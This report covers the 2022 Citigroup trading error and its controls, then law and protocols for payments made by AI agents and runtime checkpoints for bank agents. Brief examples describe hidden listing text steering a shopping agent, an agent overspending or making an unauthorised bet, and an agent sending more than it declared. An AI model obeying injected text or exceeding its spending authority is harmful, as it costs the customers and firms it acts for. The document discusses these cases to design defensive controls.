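At 08:56 a pop-up appeared with 711 messages, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some were for hard blocks, which cancelled any single order above $2 billion or 200 million shares. Most were for soft blocks, mainly on orders above $50 million or above 30% of the average daily trading in a share. The trader could cancel everything or override the soft blocks, and overrode them without scrolling down. A second box then showed that 291 orders remained, worth about $196 billion in total, and the trader clicked "OK".

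The orders went to an algorithm that would sell the shares in small slices over the rest of the day, following the usual pattern of trading volume.

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as the trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks in the order system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected on arrival at the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Reached the algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
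| Suspended after selling had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
| Free to continue until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Shares actually sold | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The PRA counts 65 hard-block messages, while the FCA counts 58 blocked orders. An order that broke both limits would have produced two messages, so seven such orders would explain the gap. Subtracting the suspended orders from the $189 billion leaves $26 billion, not $24.6 billion, a difference that matches the $1.4 billion already sold.

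The FCA credits Citigroup's controls with stopping $255 billion before any selling began. That total includes the seven orders rejected on arrival because data were missing or markets were closed for the holiday. Those orders might well have gone through on a normal day.

Four controls suspended orders after selling had begun. One of them halted sales of a share if its price had moved 15% since the order arrived. Staff had raised the threshold from 5% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices more volatile, and nobody reviewed it for two years. This control suspended only eight orders. Both regulators concluded that a 5% threshold would have reduced the amount sold.

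### The missing limit on the whole basket

The $2 billion limit applied to each order separately, so a basket of 349 orders could reach almost $700 billion without triggering it. Citigroup needed a hard block on the total value of the basket. Its New York desk had used one since May 2013, but Citigroup had never added it to the European version of the system. By 2022 the New York limit was $4 billion, about 70 times what the London trader meant to sell but less than 1% of what the trader entered, so it would have cancelled the whole basket.

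The London desk had a soft block on baskets above $100 million. It triggered, but without the price feed it could display only a message that the basket's value could not be found. According to the PRA, the trader would have had to scroll to the bottom of the 711 lines to read that message. The failed feed had therefore corrupted the figure that the trader checked and kept the most useful number out of the warning.

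The second box still showed a total, so the system could add up the individual orders without the index price. A hard block could have used the same sum. A block that relied on the index price would have needed a rule for when the price was missing, and the safe rule is to refuse the basket.

A second hard block would also have stopped every order if Citigroup had applied it to orders that went through the algorithm first. It refused orders above 95% of a share's average daily volume, but covered only those sent straight to an exchange or outside broker. Within 11 days of the incident, Citigroup had extended this block to the algorithm's orders, added the $4 billion basket limit and cut the limit on single orders to $250 million. Technical difficulty is therefore unlikely to explain why London lacked the basket limit for nine years.

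### Why monitoring did not help

The selling lasted just under 14 minutes and cost Citigroup $48 million. Because the algorithm sold in slices, it had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion by the end, and a prompt phone call to the trader could have prevented most of the loss. If the loss grew at an even rate, stopping the orders after two minutes would have kept it to about $7 million.

The team that normally watched these orders was on leave. At 08:48, eight minutes before the pop-up, it had handed over to a desk that usually dealt with outside clients' orders. The covering desk received 284 alerts within six seconds, each for an order above $25 million, and passed none of them on. Within five minutes, an index of European shares outside the UK fell to just over 4% below its previous close. The covering desk phoned other trading desks and searched the newswires for the cause, although its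 monitoring screen showed Citigroup's own orders.

Another team watched for signs of disorderly markets, but its software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later because nobody had replied.

The trader found the mistake at 09:07, on a screen showing the desk's overall risk. The trader needed several attempts to cancel and did not finish until 09:10:30. At the average rate of selling, those three and a half minutes account for about $350 million of the $1.4 billion.

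### What Citigroup paid

In May 2024 the FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. The total of £61.6 million was more than the trading loss, whereas Knight's penalty was a small fraction of its loss. The FCA said Citigroup did not dispute its findings.

The FCA based its fine on the £480.8 million that desks using the order system had earned since May 2013, when New York got its basket limit. Each year without the same limit in London therefore increased the fine.

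The TRADE's *Trader’s error sees Citigroup Global Markets face £61 million penalty* quotes a Citi spokesperson, who attributed the matter to "an individual error that was identified and corrected within minutes". This fairly describes the typing mistake, but the PRA had found weak controls well before it. Internal auditors reported in 2020 that nobody monitored how traders in Europe overrode soft blocks in this order system. On another system, traders changed a limit on the size of quotes about 985 times in 14 months without the required approval, although only 31 of the changes raised it.

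In January 2021 a software change accidentally disabled a check for duplicate orders. Four months later, Citigroup generated more than a million orders for one share, at about 600 a second, and the exchange noticed before Citigroup did. The case was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the regulator.

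### Why people dismiss warnings

Traders on the desk were already used to pop-ups that did not matter. In November 2020 one of them closed a price-limit warning that turned out to reflect a real software fault. The trader explained that the pop-up appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. *The Citi fat finger fines ... and UI design*, by the law firm Linklaters, suggests that the design may have trained traders to click through, since one click dismissed the whole list of warnings.

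Researchers call this alert fatigue, or habituation. In *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), Bravo-Lillo and colleagues had people answer the same pop-up repeatedly, then changed the text in one of its fields. With an ordinary pop-up, people were about a third as likely to respond to the change after many repetitions as after a few. Making people wait before they could close the pop-up helped, but this also became less effective with repetition. Response rates fell much less when people had to interact with the changed text itself. The participants had no money at stake, so the effect could be larger or smaller on a trading floor.

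The trader's glance at −58,000,000 illustrates a related problem, automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer over other evidence. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated 20% correctly and the most experienced 46%.

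Both experiments suggest that a confirmation should ask for something the person cannot supply out of habit. The order system could have required the trader to type the basket's intended value in dollars before sending it. A trader who believed it was $58 million would have typed that, and the system could have refused the basket because the figure did not match $444 billion. This check needs no threshold, so it would also catch a basket of $580 million that should have been $58 million. It fails if traders copy a total from the screen.

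Warnings also have to be rare enough to deserve attention. Suppose a trader sees 200 a day and one in 50,000 marks a serious mistake. Over a year of 250 working days, the trader will dismiss 49,999 harmless warnings for each one that matters. Training is unlikely to keep someone alert under those conditions. Bank staff who approve the actions of AI agents can face the same problem.

### When a warning is better than a refusal

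Replacing every soft block with a hard one would stop a lot of legitimate business. The client trade behind the 2022 accident gave Citigroup an exposure of more than $1 billion, so a basket above the $100 million warning level could easily have been genuine. In 2018 a client moved a holding to Citigroup equal to one and a half times the share's average daily trading volume. A hard block at 95% of daily volume would have stopped that order.

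Strom and colleagues (2010) measured this trade-off in a randomised trial with 1,981 hospital clinicians. One group got an alert that was close to a hard block when they prescribed warfarin, a blood thinner, with an antibiotic that can make it cause dangerous bleeding. The other group followed the usual procedure. Clinicians dropped the order in 57% of 194 cases with the alert and in 14% of 148 cases without it. The researchers nevertheless ended the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

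Requiring a second approver is a middle option between a warning that traders can dismiss and a hard block. A firm could let traders override warnings on baskets up to $1 billion, require a second person to approve baskets between $1 billion and $4 billion, and block anything larger. If one basket a day needed approval and each review took five minutes, the reviews would take about 21 hours a year, staff time worth far less than a $48 million loss.

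The second approver needs a total calculated from a different source than the one the trader used, because a colleague who looked at the field the trader checked would also have seen −58,000,000. The approver also needs enough time to look into the total and no stake in the trade going through.

### European rules for algorithmic trading

The EU's detailed requirements are in RTS 6, a regulation that has applied since January 2018 and that the UK kept after leaving the EU. A firm that trades by algorithm must limit the price, value and volume of its orders and the number of messages it sends to an exchange. It must monitor its trading in real time and be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders at once, an ability RTS 6 calls "kill functionality". Every year it must also assess its own compliance and produce a validation report.

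Under RTS 6, a firm may release a genuine order that its limits have blocked, but only in exceptional circumstances and for that specific trade. Its risk managers must verify the release and a designated person must authorise it, so a trader cannot release the order alone.

The kill function depends on someone deciding to use it. RTS 6 requires alerts within five seconds of the event. Citigroup's alerts came quickly enough, but nobody acted on them.

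Citigroup also tested each of its systems separately and never followed a test order through all of them. The PRA concluded that such a test could have revealed gaps between the systems. According to Linklaters, the two notices are more prescriptive than earlier UK guidance because they set out four hard blocks the regulators expect: on basket value, order value, each order's share of daily volume, and price.

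The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms that specialise in trading with their own money. All ten had adequate pre-trade checks, and many ran them on an internal server that blocked any order that broke a limit. The weaknesses were mostly in management. Some firms had not recorded who was responsible for a control, and some self-assessments left out parts of RTS 6. The review created no new requirements.

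The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators in the EU, organised its own review in 2024 in response to the 2022 crash. It found that most firms had built in the required checks, but their methods varied and were not always robust. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) is not binding, but national regulators are likely to use it when they inspect firms.

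ESMA considers trading algorithmic if an algorithm has set an order's price, size, timing or another such detail, even if a person authorises each order. A firm therefore cannot escape the limits by adding a human approval step.

ESMA also advises firms to consider retesting a system when they change a threshold, alter the kill switch or retrain a machine-learning component, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a major untested change. A firm that buys an algorithm from a supplier must be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent. *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a summary by the law firm CMS, reports that ESMA treats hard blocks as mandatory and soft blocks as strongly recommended. According to Deloitte, ESMA expects firms to check cumulative totals as well as single orders.

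### Stops held by the exchange

An exchange can halt trading even if every check inside a firm has failed. On 6 May 2010 a large US investor was using an algorithm to sell $4.1 billion of share-index futures at a pace tied to trading volume, regardless of price. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures, described what followed in a joint report that September. At 14:45:28, as prices collapsed, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover.

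The five-second pause was too short for anyone to investigate, but it gave buyers time to return. One episode is not enough to prove that the pause caused the recovery. Individual shares had no common pause across exchanges, and many kept falling. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those moments earlier.

US exchanges now keep each share within a moving price band and pause trading in it for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds. They also halt the whole market when the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day. A fall of just over 4%, like the one in European shares in 2022, would not trigger a market-wide halt. An exchange has to set its thresholds loosely because it cannot tell from prices and orders whether a trader made a mistake or is reacting to bad news.

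Pauses can also add to the confusion. On 24 August 2015 US exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. A fund's price depends on the shares it holds, so traders struggled to value funds while some of those shares were not trading.

In the UK, the FCA's *Supporting equity market transparency and considering market structure developments* (2026) opened a consultation in July that closed on 16 October. A&O Shearman notes that the proposals include guidance on how trading venues should handle outages, and would move rules from RTS 7, the trading-venue counterpart of RTS 6, into the FCA's handbook.

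Exchanges also refuse single orders that are too large, but staff can get around a refusal by resubmitting the order in pieces. This happened with the client's holding in 2018, when Citigroup was supposed to buy and sell the same 3,516,027 shares at the day's closing price so that the two orders would cancel out. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Citigroup's staff saw only the rejected purchase, split it in two and resubmitted an order for the first 2 million shares without a price limit. By the time they noticed the rejected sale, the closing auction was over. The purchase had pushed up the closing price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

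## Payments made by AI agents: proof of permission and who bears the loss

The Citigroup trader was at the screen and could have read the warnings. An AI agent that shops or pays bills for someone may act while that person is asleep, so the bank or shop needs another way to check whether the person agreed to the payment.

A bank may normally take money from an account only if the account holder has authorised the payment. If a thief makes the payment, the law divides the loss between the customer and the bank. When an AI agent spends too much or buys the wrong thing, the payment fits neither case well, because the customer gave the agent permission to pay, but not for that amount or that purchase.

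### US consumers: Regulation E

Regulation E covers debit cards and electronic transfers from US consumers' accounts. It treats a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer did not benefit. A consumer who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of discovering the loss bears at most $50. After that the maximum is usually $500, but a consumer who doesn't report unauthorised transfers within 60 days of the bank sending a statement can lose whatever the thief takes from then on.

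These limits do not apply if the consumer gave the card, password or other means of access to the person who made the transfer. The official commentary on the regulation gives the example of a relative or co-worker who spends more than the consumer allowed. The consumer bears the whole loss until they tell the bank that this person may no longer make transfers.

Suppose a customer gives a shopping agent her debit card details and tells it to spend no more than $120, but it spends $400. If a court treats the company that runs the agent as the person she gave access to, the exception applies and she bears the loss. If it treats the agent as her tool, the payment counts as her own. The bank can also argue that she benefited if the goods arrived. Her claim is stronger if a criminal took over the agent, because she never gave the criminal access.

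The exception makes sense for relatives, since a bank cannot know what a customer told her nephew, but less sense for an agent whose spending limit the bank could have received and enforced. A customer who tells only the AI company to stop may still bear the loss, because the exception ends only when she notifies the bank. For credit cards, Regulation Z caps the customer's loss at $50. But the cap applies only when the user had no actual, implied or apparent authority, so an agent that was given the card raises much the same problem.

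### US businesses: Article 4A and the security procedure

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the US states have adopted, governs most bank transfers by businesses. A business and its bank can agree on a security procedure, such as a code or a call back to the business. If an order passes the procedure, the bank may treat it as the business's order even if nobody there authorised it.

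The procedure must be commercially reasonable, and the bank must have followed it in good faith. Courts consider the usual size, type and frequency of the customer's payments, the alternatives the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers use. The business can shift the loss to the bank by proving that the thief did not get in through the business's own staff or systems.

In 2010 thieves used the login of Choice Escrow, a Missouri property-services company, to send $440,000 to Cyprus. The company's bank, BancorpSouth, had offered to require two people to approve each transfer, but the company had declined. In 2014 a federal appeals court held that Choice Escrow had to bear the loss.

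An agent holds its owner's genuine credentials, so its orders pass the procedure for verifying payment orders. If a firm lets an agent pay invoices of up to $5,000 and the agent sends $50,000, the procedure confirms that the order came from the firm's system but does not detect that it exceeded the firm's internal limit. The firm will probably bear the loss.

The firm can better protect itself by giving the limit to the bank. Under Article 4A, the bank must also follow a customer's written instructions on which orders to accept, unless the instructions conflict with the customer's agreement with the bank or arrive too late to act on. If the bank has agreed to refuse the agent's orders above $5,000 but pays one for $50,000, it cannot rely on the security procedure to hold the firm to that order. A limit written only in the agent's instructions would not stop the payment or shift the loss to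 the bank.

A procedure that was reasonable for a bookkeeper who sends ten payments a week may be inadequate for software that can send hundreds an hour. A bank would find it harder to defend the old procedure if it knew that its customer had switched to such software.

### Strong customer authentication and refunds in Europe

Banks in the EU and the UK must usually apply strong customer authentication to electronic payments. Customers must prove who they are with at least two of three things: something only they know, something only they have, and a physical characteristic such as a fingerprint. For most online payments, the bank must also tie the approval to a specific amount and payee.

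This works for an agent that finds a product and waits for its owner to approve the purchase. It works much less well for an agent that buys on its own, because the owner does not yet know the amount when setting the limits and is absent when the agent pays. A merchant can sometimes authenticate the customer once, when they make an agreement, and collect later payments under it. Giving the agent banking passcodes is a poor solution, because a customer who is grossly negligent in keeping them safe can bear the whole loss.

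The bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the customer is committing fraud. The customer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss, or £35 in the UK, if a thief used a lost or stolen card. If the customer denies authorising a payment, the bank has to prove that they did. A log showing that someone used the card or app correctly is not necessarily enough.

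A European customer whose agent spends too much therefore has a better argument than an American customer. She can argue that she never consented to the payment, though the bank can reply that she authenticated the agent and never told the bank about her limit. She may also be able to recover a payment she did authorise. She has eight weeks to request a refund if a merchant initiated the payment, her authorisation did not state the exact amount, and the amount was more than she could reasonably have expected. This right does not help her if the agent bought the wrong product at a fair price.

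| Account | Who bears the loss if a thief pays | Who bears it if an agent exceeds its instructions |
|---|---|---|
| US consumer (Regulation E) | The bank, apart from $50 or $500 if the customer reports in time | Probably the customer, who gave the agent access |
| US business (Article 4A) | Usually the business if the order passed a reasonable procedure, otherwise the bank | Probably the business, unless the bank ignored a written limit it had agreed to apply |
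| EU or UK consumer | The bank, apart from up to €50 or £35 | Unsettled, and may depend on what the customer agreed with the bank |

The UK Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), published in July, acknowledges that the UK's payment rules predate AI and may not fully accommodate agents. It asks whether the provisions on consent, authentication and liability for unauthorised payments need to change. The government has already committed to revoking the detailed authentication rules so that the FCA can write more flexible ones.

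A separate UK scheme reimburses customers whom fraudsters trick into sending a bank transfer. The law firm Freshfields (2026) explains that the sending and receiving payment firms split the cost equally, up to £85,000. Freshfields warns that a similar rule for agents could expose payment firms to large losses because agents can authorise payments quickly and at scale. The existing scheme covers deception by a fraudster, so it would not help a customer whose agent made a mistake.

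### How a signed mandate works

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open specification that replaces the click on a "buy" button with signed records called mandates. *Agents of Commerce*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes three mandates in the first version, for the buyer's intent, the cart's contents and the payment. The current version, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two, a checkout mandate for what the agent may buy and a payment mandate for how it may pay. Each starts as an "open" mandate that contains only limits, and the agent later adds a "closed" one for a particular purchase.

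A purchase without the user present works as follows:

1. The agent drafts the limits from the user's request. A screen run by ordinary software, with no language model involved, shows them to the user, who signs. The open mandates name the agent's cryptographic key, so no other agent can use them, and should expire as soon as the task allows.
2. The agent chooses a product, and the shop returns a signed checkout with the items and the price.
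3. The agent signs the closed mandates. Each contains a hash of the checkout, a short code calculated from its contents. If anyone changes the price or an item, the code no longer matches.
4. The credential provider, which holds the user's payment details, compares the payment with the signed limits. If it passes, the provider issues a credential restricted to that checkout.
5. The shop checks the purchase against the limits on what the agent may buy. The shop's payment processor confirms that the credential belongs to this checkout, and then takes the payment.
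6. The shop and the processor return signed receipts, which the parties can use as evidence in a dispute.

All these checks must run in conventional code, even if a company uses a language model for the rest of its role. The specification treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker. It also has the agent show each party only the limits that party needs. For example, a shop that knew a buyer would pay $120 would have less reason to offer $90.

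AP2 lets one company take several or even all of its five roles, which makes the checks less independent. If the same company supplies the agent, the approval screen and the credential, a single fault or commercial interest could affect every check. Buncefield had a similar weakness, because one contractor looked after both the gauge and the switch. The shop also has a reason to approve a sale, so the credential provider's check matters more when the provider and the shop are separate businesses.

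The user's signature can also fail to catch an error in the limit. If the user asks for shoes under $120 and the agent drafts a limit of $1,200, the user has to notice the extra zero before signing. Having the user type in the intended maximum would guard against this, as it would have for the Citigroup basket.

### Santander's live payment

Card networks have built their own versions of these controls. Mastercard launched Agent Pay in April 2025, and Digital Watch's *Santander and Mastercard complete Europe’s first AI agent payment* describes it as letting agents pay within limits the consumer sets beforehand. A registered agent receives a token that substitutes for the card number, and the network can restrict or cancel the token without replacing the card.

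On 2 March 2026, Santander (2026) announced what it called Europe's first live payment carried out from start to finish by an AI agent. *Santander and Mastercard Pilot Agentic Commerce* (Grant, 2026) reports that the agent bought a T-shirt in Spain. The payment went through the bank's live systems but in a controlled environment, with predefined limits and permissions. PayOS, a payments company, coordinated the steps between the parties. Santander said the pilot was not a commercial launch and that the bank would do further testing.

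Mastercard's network makes the agent visible in the payment, so the bank can tell an agent's purchases from those its customer makes personally. The bank can then set a lower limit for the agent than for the customer, or ask the customer to approve anything unusual.

One successful T-shirt purchase is evidence that the systems can work together. Santander's announcement does not mention the price, the limits or any attempt to exceed them. It would have been more informative to send the agent to a shop it was not allowed to use, or have it submit the same purchase twice, and report whether the bank refused.

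### A pair of shoes under $120

Suppose a customer signs a mandate for one pair of running shoes in her size, from either of two named shops, by Friday. The total must be under $120, including tax and delivery.

On Wednesday the agent finds a pair at the first shop for $104, with $5 for delivery. The shop sends a signed checkout for $109. The credential provider confirms the amount, the payee and the date, and issues a credential for that checkout only. The shop confirms that the order is for one pair in the right size, and the payment goes through. If the shop tried to use the same credential for a second pair, the payment processor should refuse the payment because the credential would not match the new checkout.

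If the agent had instead chosen a $115 pair with $9 for delivery, the total would have been $124. The credential provider would have refused to issue a credential and returned a signed receipt giving the reason. The agent could then have tried another pair. A mandate that limited only the price of the shoes would have allowed this purchase, so the parties need to agree on what a limit includes.

Suppose the second shop also hosts outside sellers, and one of them hides text in a product listing that tells shopping agents to rank its shoes first. The agent buys a pair for $119, but the shoes are badly made and cannot be returned. The purchase passes every check because the shop is on the list, the size and price are right, and it is still Thursday. A person who looked at the reviews would not have bought the shoes.

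The signed record could even weaken the customer's position, because it shows that she agreed to terms the purchase met. She may be able to dispute the payment under the card network's rules if the shoes are counterfeit or not as described. If they match the description but are a bad choice, she will probably bear the loss. The EU's strict liability rules would not help her, because they do not cover purely financial losses.

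She could have ruled out outside sellers and required free returns. AP2 lets developers add new kinds of limit if they specify exactly how software should test them. Software can test for return rights if shops publish them in a standard form. Developers can't specify an exact test for "good value", and Koch would keep fairness out of a purchasing gate for the same reason.

AP2's documentation lists accountability among the problems that existing payment systems cannot solve, but the specification covers only the evidence used in disputes, so who pays still depends on contracts and law. The current version also does not cover delegation from one shopping agent to another. UK Finance (2025), the trade body for British banks, warns that a flaw in one agent can spread errors through a chain of others and make it hard to tell which company was responsible.

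### Many small payments and the cumulative cap

An agent allowed to spend up to $50 per order on household goods could spend $1,500 in an hour by placing 30 orders, much as the company's purchasing agent could split an order to stay under EUR 5,000. This might happen because a programming error repeats an order whenever the shop is slow to confirm it.

AP2 prohibits an agent from presenting another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one. This is meant to stop the agent from using one mandate for several purchases. But the rule relies on the agent to comply, and the protocol otherwise treats the agent as a potential attacker. The rule becomes a hard limit only if the credential provider keeps its own record of used mandates and refuses to accept one twice.

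For permissions meant to cover many purchases, the usual answer is a cumulative cap. The bank or credential provider allows a payment only if:

completed payments + pending payments + new payment ≤ cap for the period

With a cap of $200 a day, the agent could make four purchases of $50, and the provider would refuse the fifth. The provider must reserve the money for each purchase as soon as it issues the credential. Otherwise the agent could request ten credentials at once, and each request would appear to fit under the cap because none of the other purchases had been paid for yet. Knight Capital's position limits had the same weakness because they did not count outstanding orders.

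If a $200 daily cap resets at midnight, the agent can spend $200 at 23:55 and another $200 ten minutes later. Applying the cap to any 24-hour period prevents this. An agent stuck in a loop of buying and returning goods will also never reach its cap if each refund immediately restores the allowance.

The cap should cover all of the agent's payments combined. Three cards from different banks, each with a $200 daily cap, would let it spend $600 a day, and none of the banks would see the total. Either the customer must give the agent only one way to pay, or a single provider must issue all the credentials.

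Payment systems already use caps like this. EU banks may skip strong authentication for online payments of up to €30, provided that the payments since the last authentication number no more than five or total no more than €100. In the UK, a customer can use a variable recurring payment to let another company start payments from their bank account, up to an agreed maximum for each payment and each period. The bank enforces both limits, so they still apply if the company's software is faulty. The *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* proposes giving payment companies a legal right to lodge such mandates with banks, which could make such limits more widely available to agents.

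### What the FCA expects

The FCA published its expectations for firms in *Our approach to Agentic AI* on 24 November 2026. According to The Paypers, a payments news site, firms should decide whether to accept a payment when an AI agent gives the instruction or controls the digital wallet the money comes from, and should weigh the liabilities they could take on by accepting it.

Before accepting a payment from an AI agent, a firm needs to work out how to tell that it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. It also needs a way for customers to get help when something goes wrong. A signed mandate can establish consent and permission, but customers will still need someone to contact about a problem with a payment that met the mandate's terms.

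Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms* reports that firms must show they understand how much autonomy their systems have and can control the risks "in real time and in stress situations". The firm and its senior managers remain responsible even if another company supplies the agent. The FCA can fine firms, ban individuals from regulated work and prosecute. Technology companies may also need authorisation if their agents provide payment services, whatever they call themselves.

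The timing was connected with the UK launch of Meta's personal agent, Muse. Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) notes that an update can change an agent's legal position by letting it take a new action or reducing human oversight. A bank that has approved an agent for checking balances should therefore be able to block an update that lets it make transfers. The FCA and three other regulators had already explained, in the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), how existing law applies to personal agents. (The DRCF is the forum through which they coordinate digital regulation.)

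These expectations include no spending limit and no rule for dividing a loss between a bank and an AI company. More detailed rules may follow. The FCA plans a trusted framework covering agents' identity, authority, accountability and execution, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Pinsent Masons reports that the Treasury calls such a framework a "high" priority.

The FCA has also overseen live tests. In September 2026 the payments company GoCardless and the food bank charity Trussell let donors set up a Direct Debit, a UK arrangement for collecting regular payments, by chatting with an agent. GoCardless' *Five lessons from testing agentic payments with the FCA* (2026) concludes that such payments suit agents better than cards do, because the payer agrees an amount and a schedule and can cancel at any time. The company sells Direct Debit services, so it has an interest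 in that conclusion. The donor also confirmed each arrangement on a GoCardless checkout page, so the test provides little evidence about agents that make payments without a person's confirmation.

In a survey commissioned by GoCardless, 44% of respondents thought the company providing the agent should put a payment mistake right. Under current law, however, the customer's claim is usually against the bank, and the AI company's terms may limit what it owes. Freshfields suggests that banks negotiate contracts with agent developers to share the risk. Such contracts could compensate the bank, but customers would benefit only if the bank had to refund them or chose to.

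### Escrow and underwriting

Another approach is to set money aside before the agent starts work. *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes one such proposal, the Agentic Risk Standard, which researchers from Microsoft Research, Columbia University, Google DeepMind, Virtuals Protocol and T54 Labs published in April. They argue that safer models make failures less likely but cannot guarantee that customers get their money back.

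The customer's fee for an ordinary task, such as writing a report, goes into escrow, an account that releases the money only after someone has verified the work. If a task gives the agent access to the customer's own money, the provider must first post collateral. An underwriter can also promise, for a premium, to reimburse the customer if the agent fails.

Lichtenberg gives the example of an agent that is told to convert $10,000 into Canadian dollars and loses the money on an unauthorised bet. He overstates the problem when he writes that nobody currently has to repay it, since the customer might have a claim in contract or negligence. But such a claim could take years and cost more than the loss, whereas the standard would give the customer a promise of payment from the start.

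Holding the agent's fee in escrow would cover little of a $10,000 loss. If the agent charges $20 for the conversion, withholding that fee still leaves the customer $9,980 short. Full collateral would cover the loss, but a provider handling 10,000 such jobs at once would need to set aside $100 million.

Underwriting needs less capital, but it requires an estimate of how often the agent fails. If the agent loses the full $10,000 once in 1,000 jobs, the underwriter must charge $10 a job to break even before expenses. If the underwriter charges that price and the true rate is one in 200, it loses an average of $40 a job. As with a learned safety trip, confirming a rate below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 jobs without a failure, and a new version of the model could make those results obsolete. The researchers expect accurate pricing to be the main bottleneck.

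Many jobs may also fail at once. At a failure rate of one in 1,000, an underwriter covering 10,000 jobs a day would collect $100,000 in daily premiums and pay out about the same in claims. If a faulty update made a tenth of one day's jobs fail, the claims would come to $10 million. Users' protection is certain only while the underwriter can pay, although Wenyue Hua of Microsoft Research told Fortune that the standard makes it "deterministic, not probabilistic".

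The parties also have to agree on what counts as failure. It is easy to verify that an agent sent money to the wrong account, but harder to establish that a poor investment within the customer's limits was a failure. If the underwriter covers bad choices, customers may take more risks with its money. If it excludes them, a customer whose agent chooses badly gets nothing. An underwriter could reduce its losses by requiring agents to have spending caps and independent checks, as insurers require sprinklers in warehouses. This requirement would give providers a reason to install these controls before a regulator demanded them.

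### Stopping the agent and recovering the money

A customer who sees an agent overspending can cancel its token or mandate, which blocks further purchases but doesn't return money that has already reached a shop or another account. For a card purchase, the customer can ask the shop for a refund or dispute the payment through the bank.

Bank transfers are harder to recover. Under Article 4A, once the recipient's bank has accepted a payment, the sender usually needs that bank's agreement to cancel it. Even then, the payment can be cancelled only for certain reasons, such as being a duplicate or going to someone who was not entitled to it. An agent's poor choice of supplier is not one of those reasons. If the bank does agree, the recipient may already have spent the money.

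Consumers seem to trust AI more with advice than with purchases. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) cites a survey in which 66% trusted AI to compare prices but only 11% trusted it to place an order. People also worried far more about an unauthorised payment they could not undo than about a bad café recommendation.

A bank can give customers time to react by holding a payment before it leaves the account. UK payment firms may delay some transfers by up to 72 hours when they have reasonable grounds to suspect that a fraudster has tricked the customer. For payments made by agents, a bank could offer a shorter hold whenever the recipient is new and alert the customer immediately. An hour's delay would rarely matter for an electricity bill, but it could cause the customer to miss out on a concert ticket, and it would not help someone who slept through the alert.

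## AI agents in banks: a checkpoint before every action

A signed payment mandate shows a bank what a customer has allowed an outside agent to spend. Banks and insurers also run their own agents, which can pay suppliers, settle claims or place trades with the firm's money. These agents hold valid credentials for the firm's systems, which will carry out the agents' requests unless something checks them first.

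Many financial firms are still experimenting with AI agents. Khaleej Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) cites a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey in which 52% of financial-sector respondents reported actively using AI agents. More than half of that group, or 29% of all respondents, were only running pilots.

Two non-binding documents published in 2026 describe how firms could check what their agents do. One comes from Singapore and the other from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities.

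### Singapore's framework

On 3 July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published the white paper *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). According to PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*, MAS developed it with Ant International, Circle, HSBC, JPMorganChase, Manulife, Mastercard, OCBC and Visa.

Banks have long tested models before using them. A-Team Insight's *MAS Moves Agentic AI Governance From Model Oversight to Runtime Control* describes SAFR as a shift towards controls that operate as a system acts. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) explains that the framework puts a checkpoint between every decision an agent makes and its execution. The agent should declare each action first, and the action should go ahead only after the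 checkpoint has confirmed the agent's authority to take it and assessed the risk.

For example, an agent that pays a bank's suppliers might first declare a $30,000 payment to a cleaning company from a particular account. The checkpoint can then test those details, but the test is useful only if the bank carries out exactly what the agent declared. The agent should not hold the credentials that move the money, because it could then declare $3,000 and send $30,000.

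The checkpoint then compares the proposal with the agent's authority. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* notes that the institution itself sets the mandates, policies and risk boundaries. If the bank lets this agent pay approved suppliers up to $50,000, the cleaning company's invoice passes.

A payment within the agent's authority can still be risky. If the cleaning company changed its bank details yesterday, the assessment should consider that the invoice may come from a fraudster. The checkpoint could then hold the payment and refer it to a person for review. The framework covers when human oversight should start and what the institution should record for each decision, according to WongPartnership's *MAS publishes industry white paper on safeguards for AI agents*. A useful record here would include the proposed payment, the rule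 that stopped it, the change of bank details and the reviewer's decision. Baker McKenzie says the records should help the institution review what happened, hold someone accountable and put things right.

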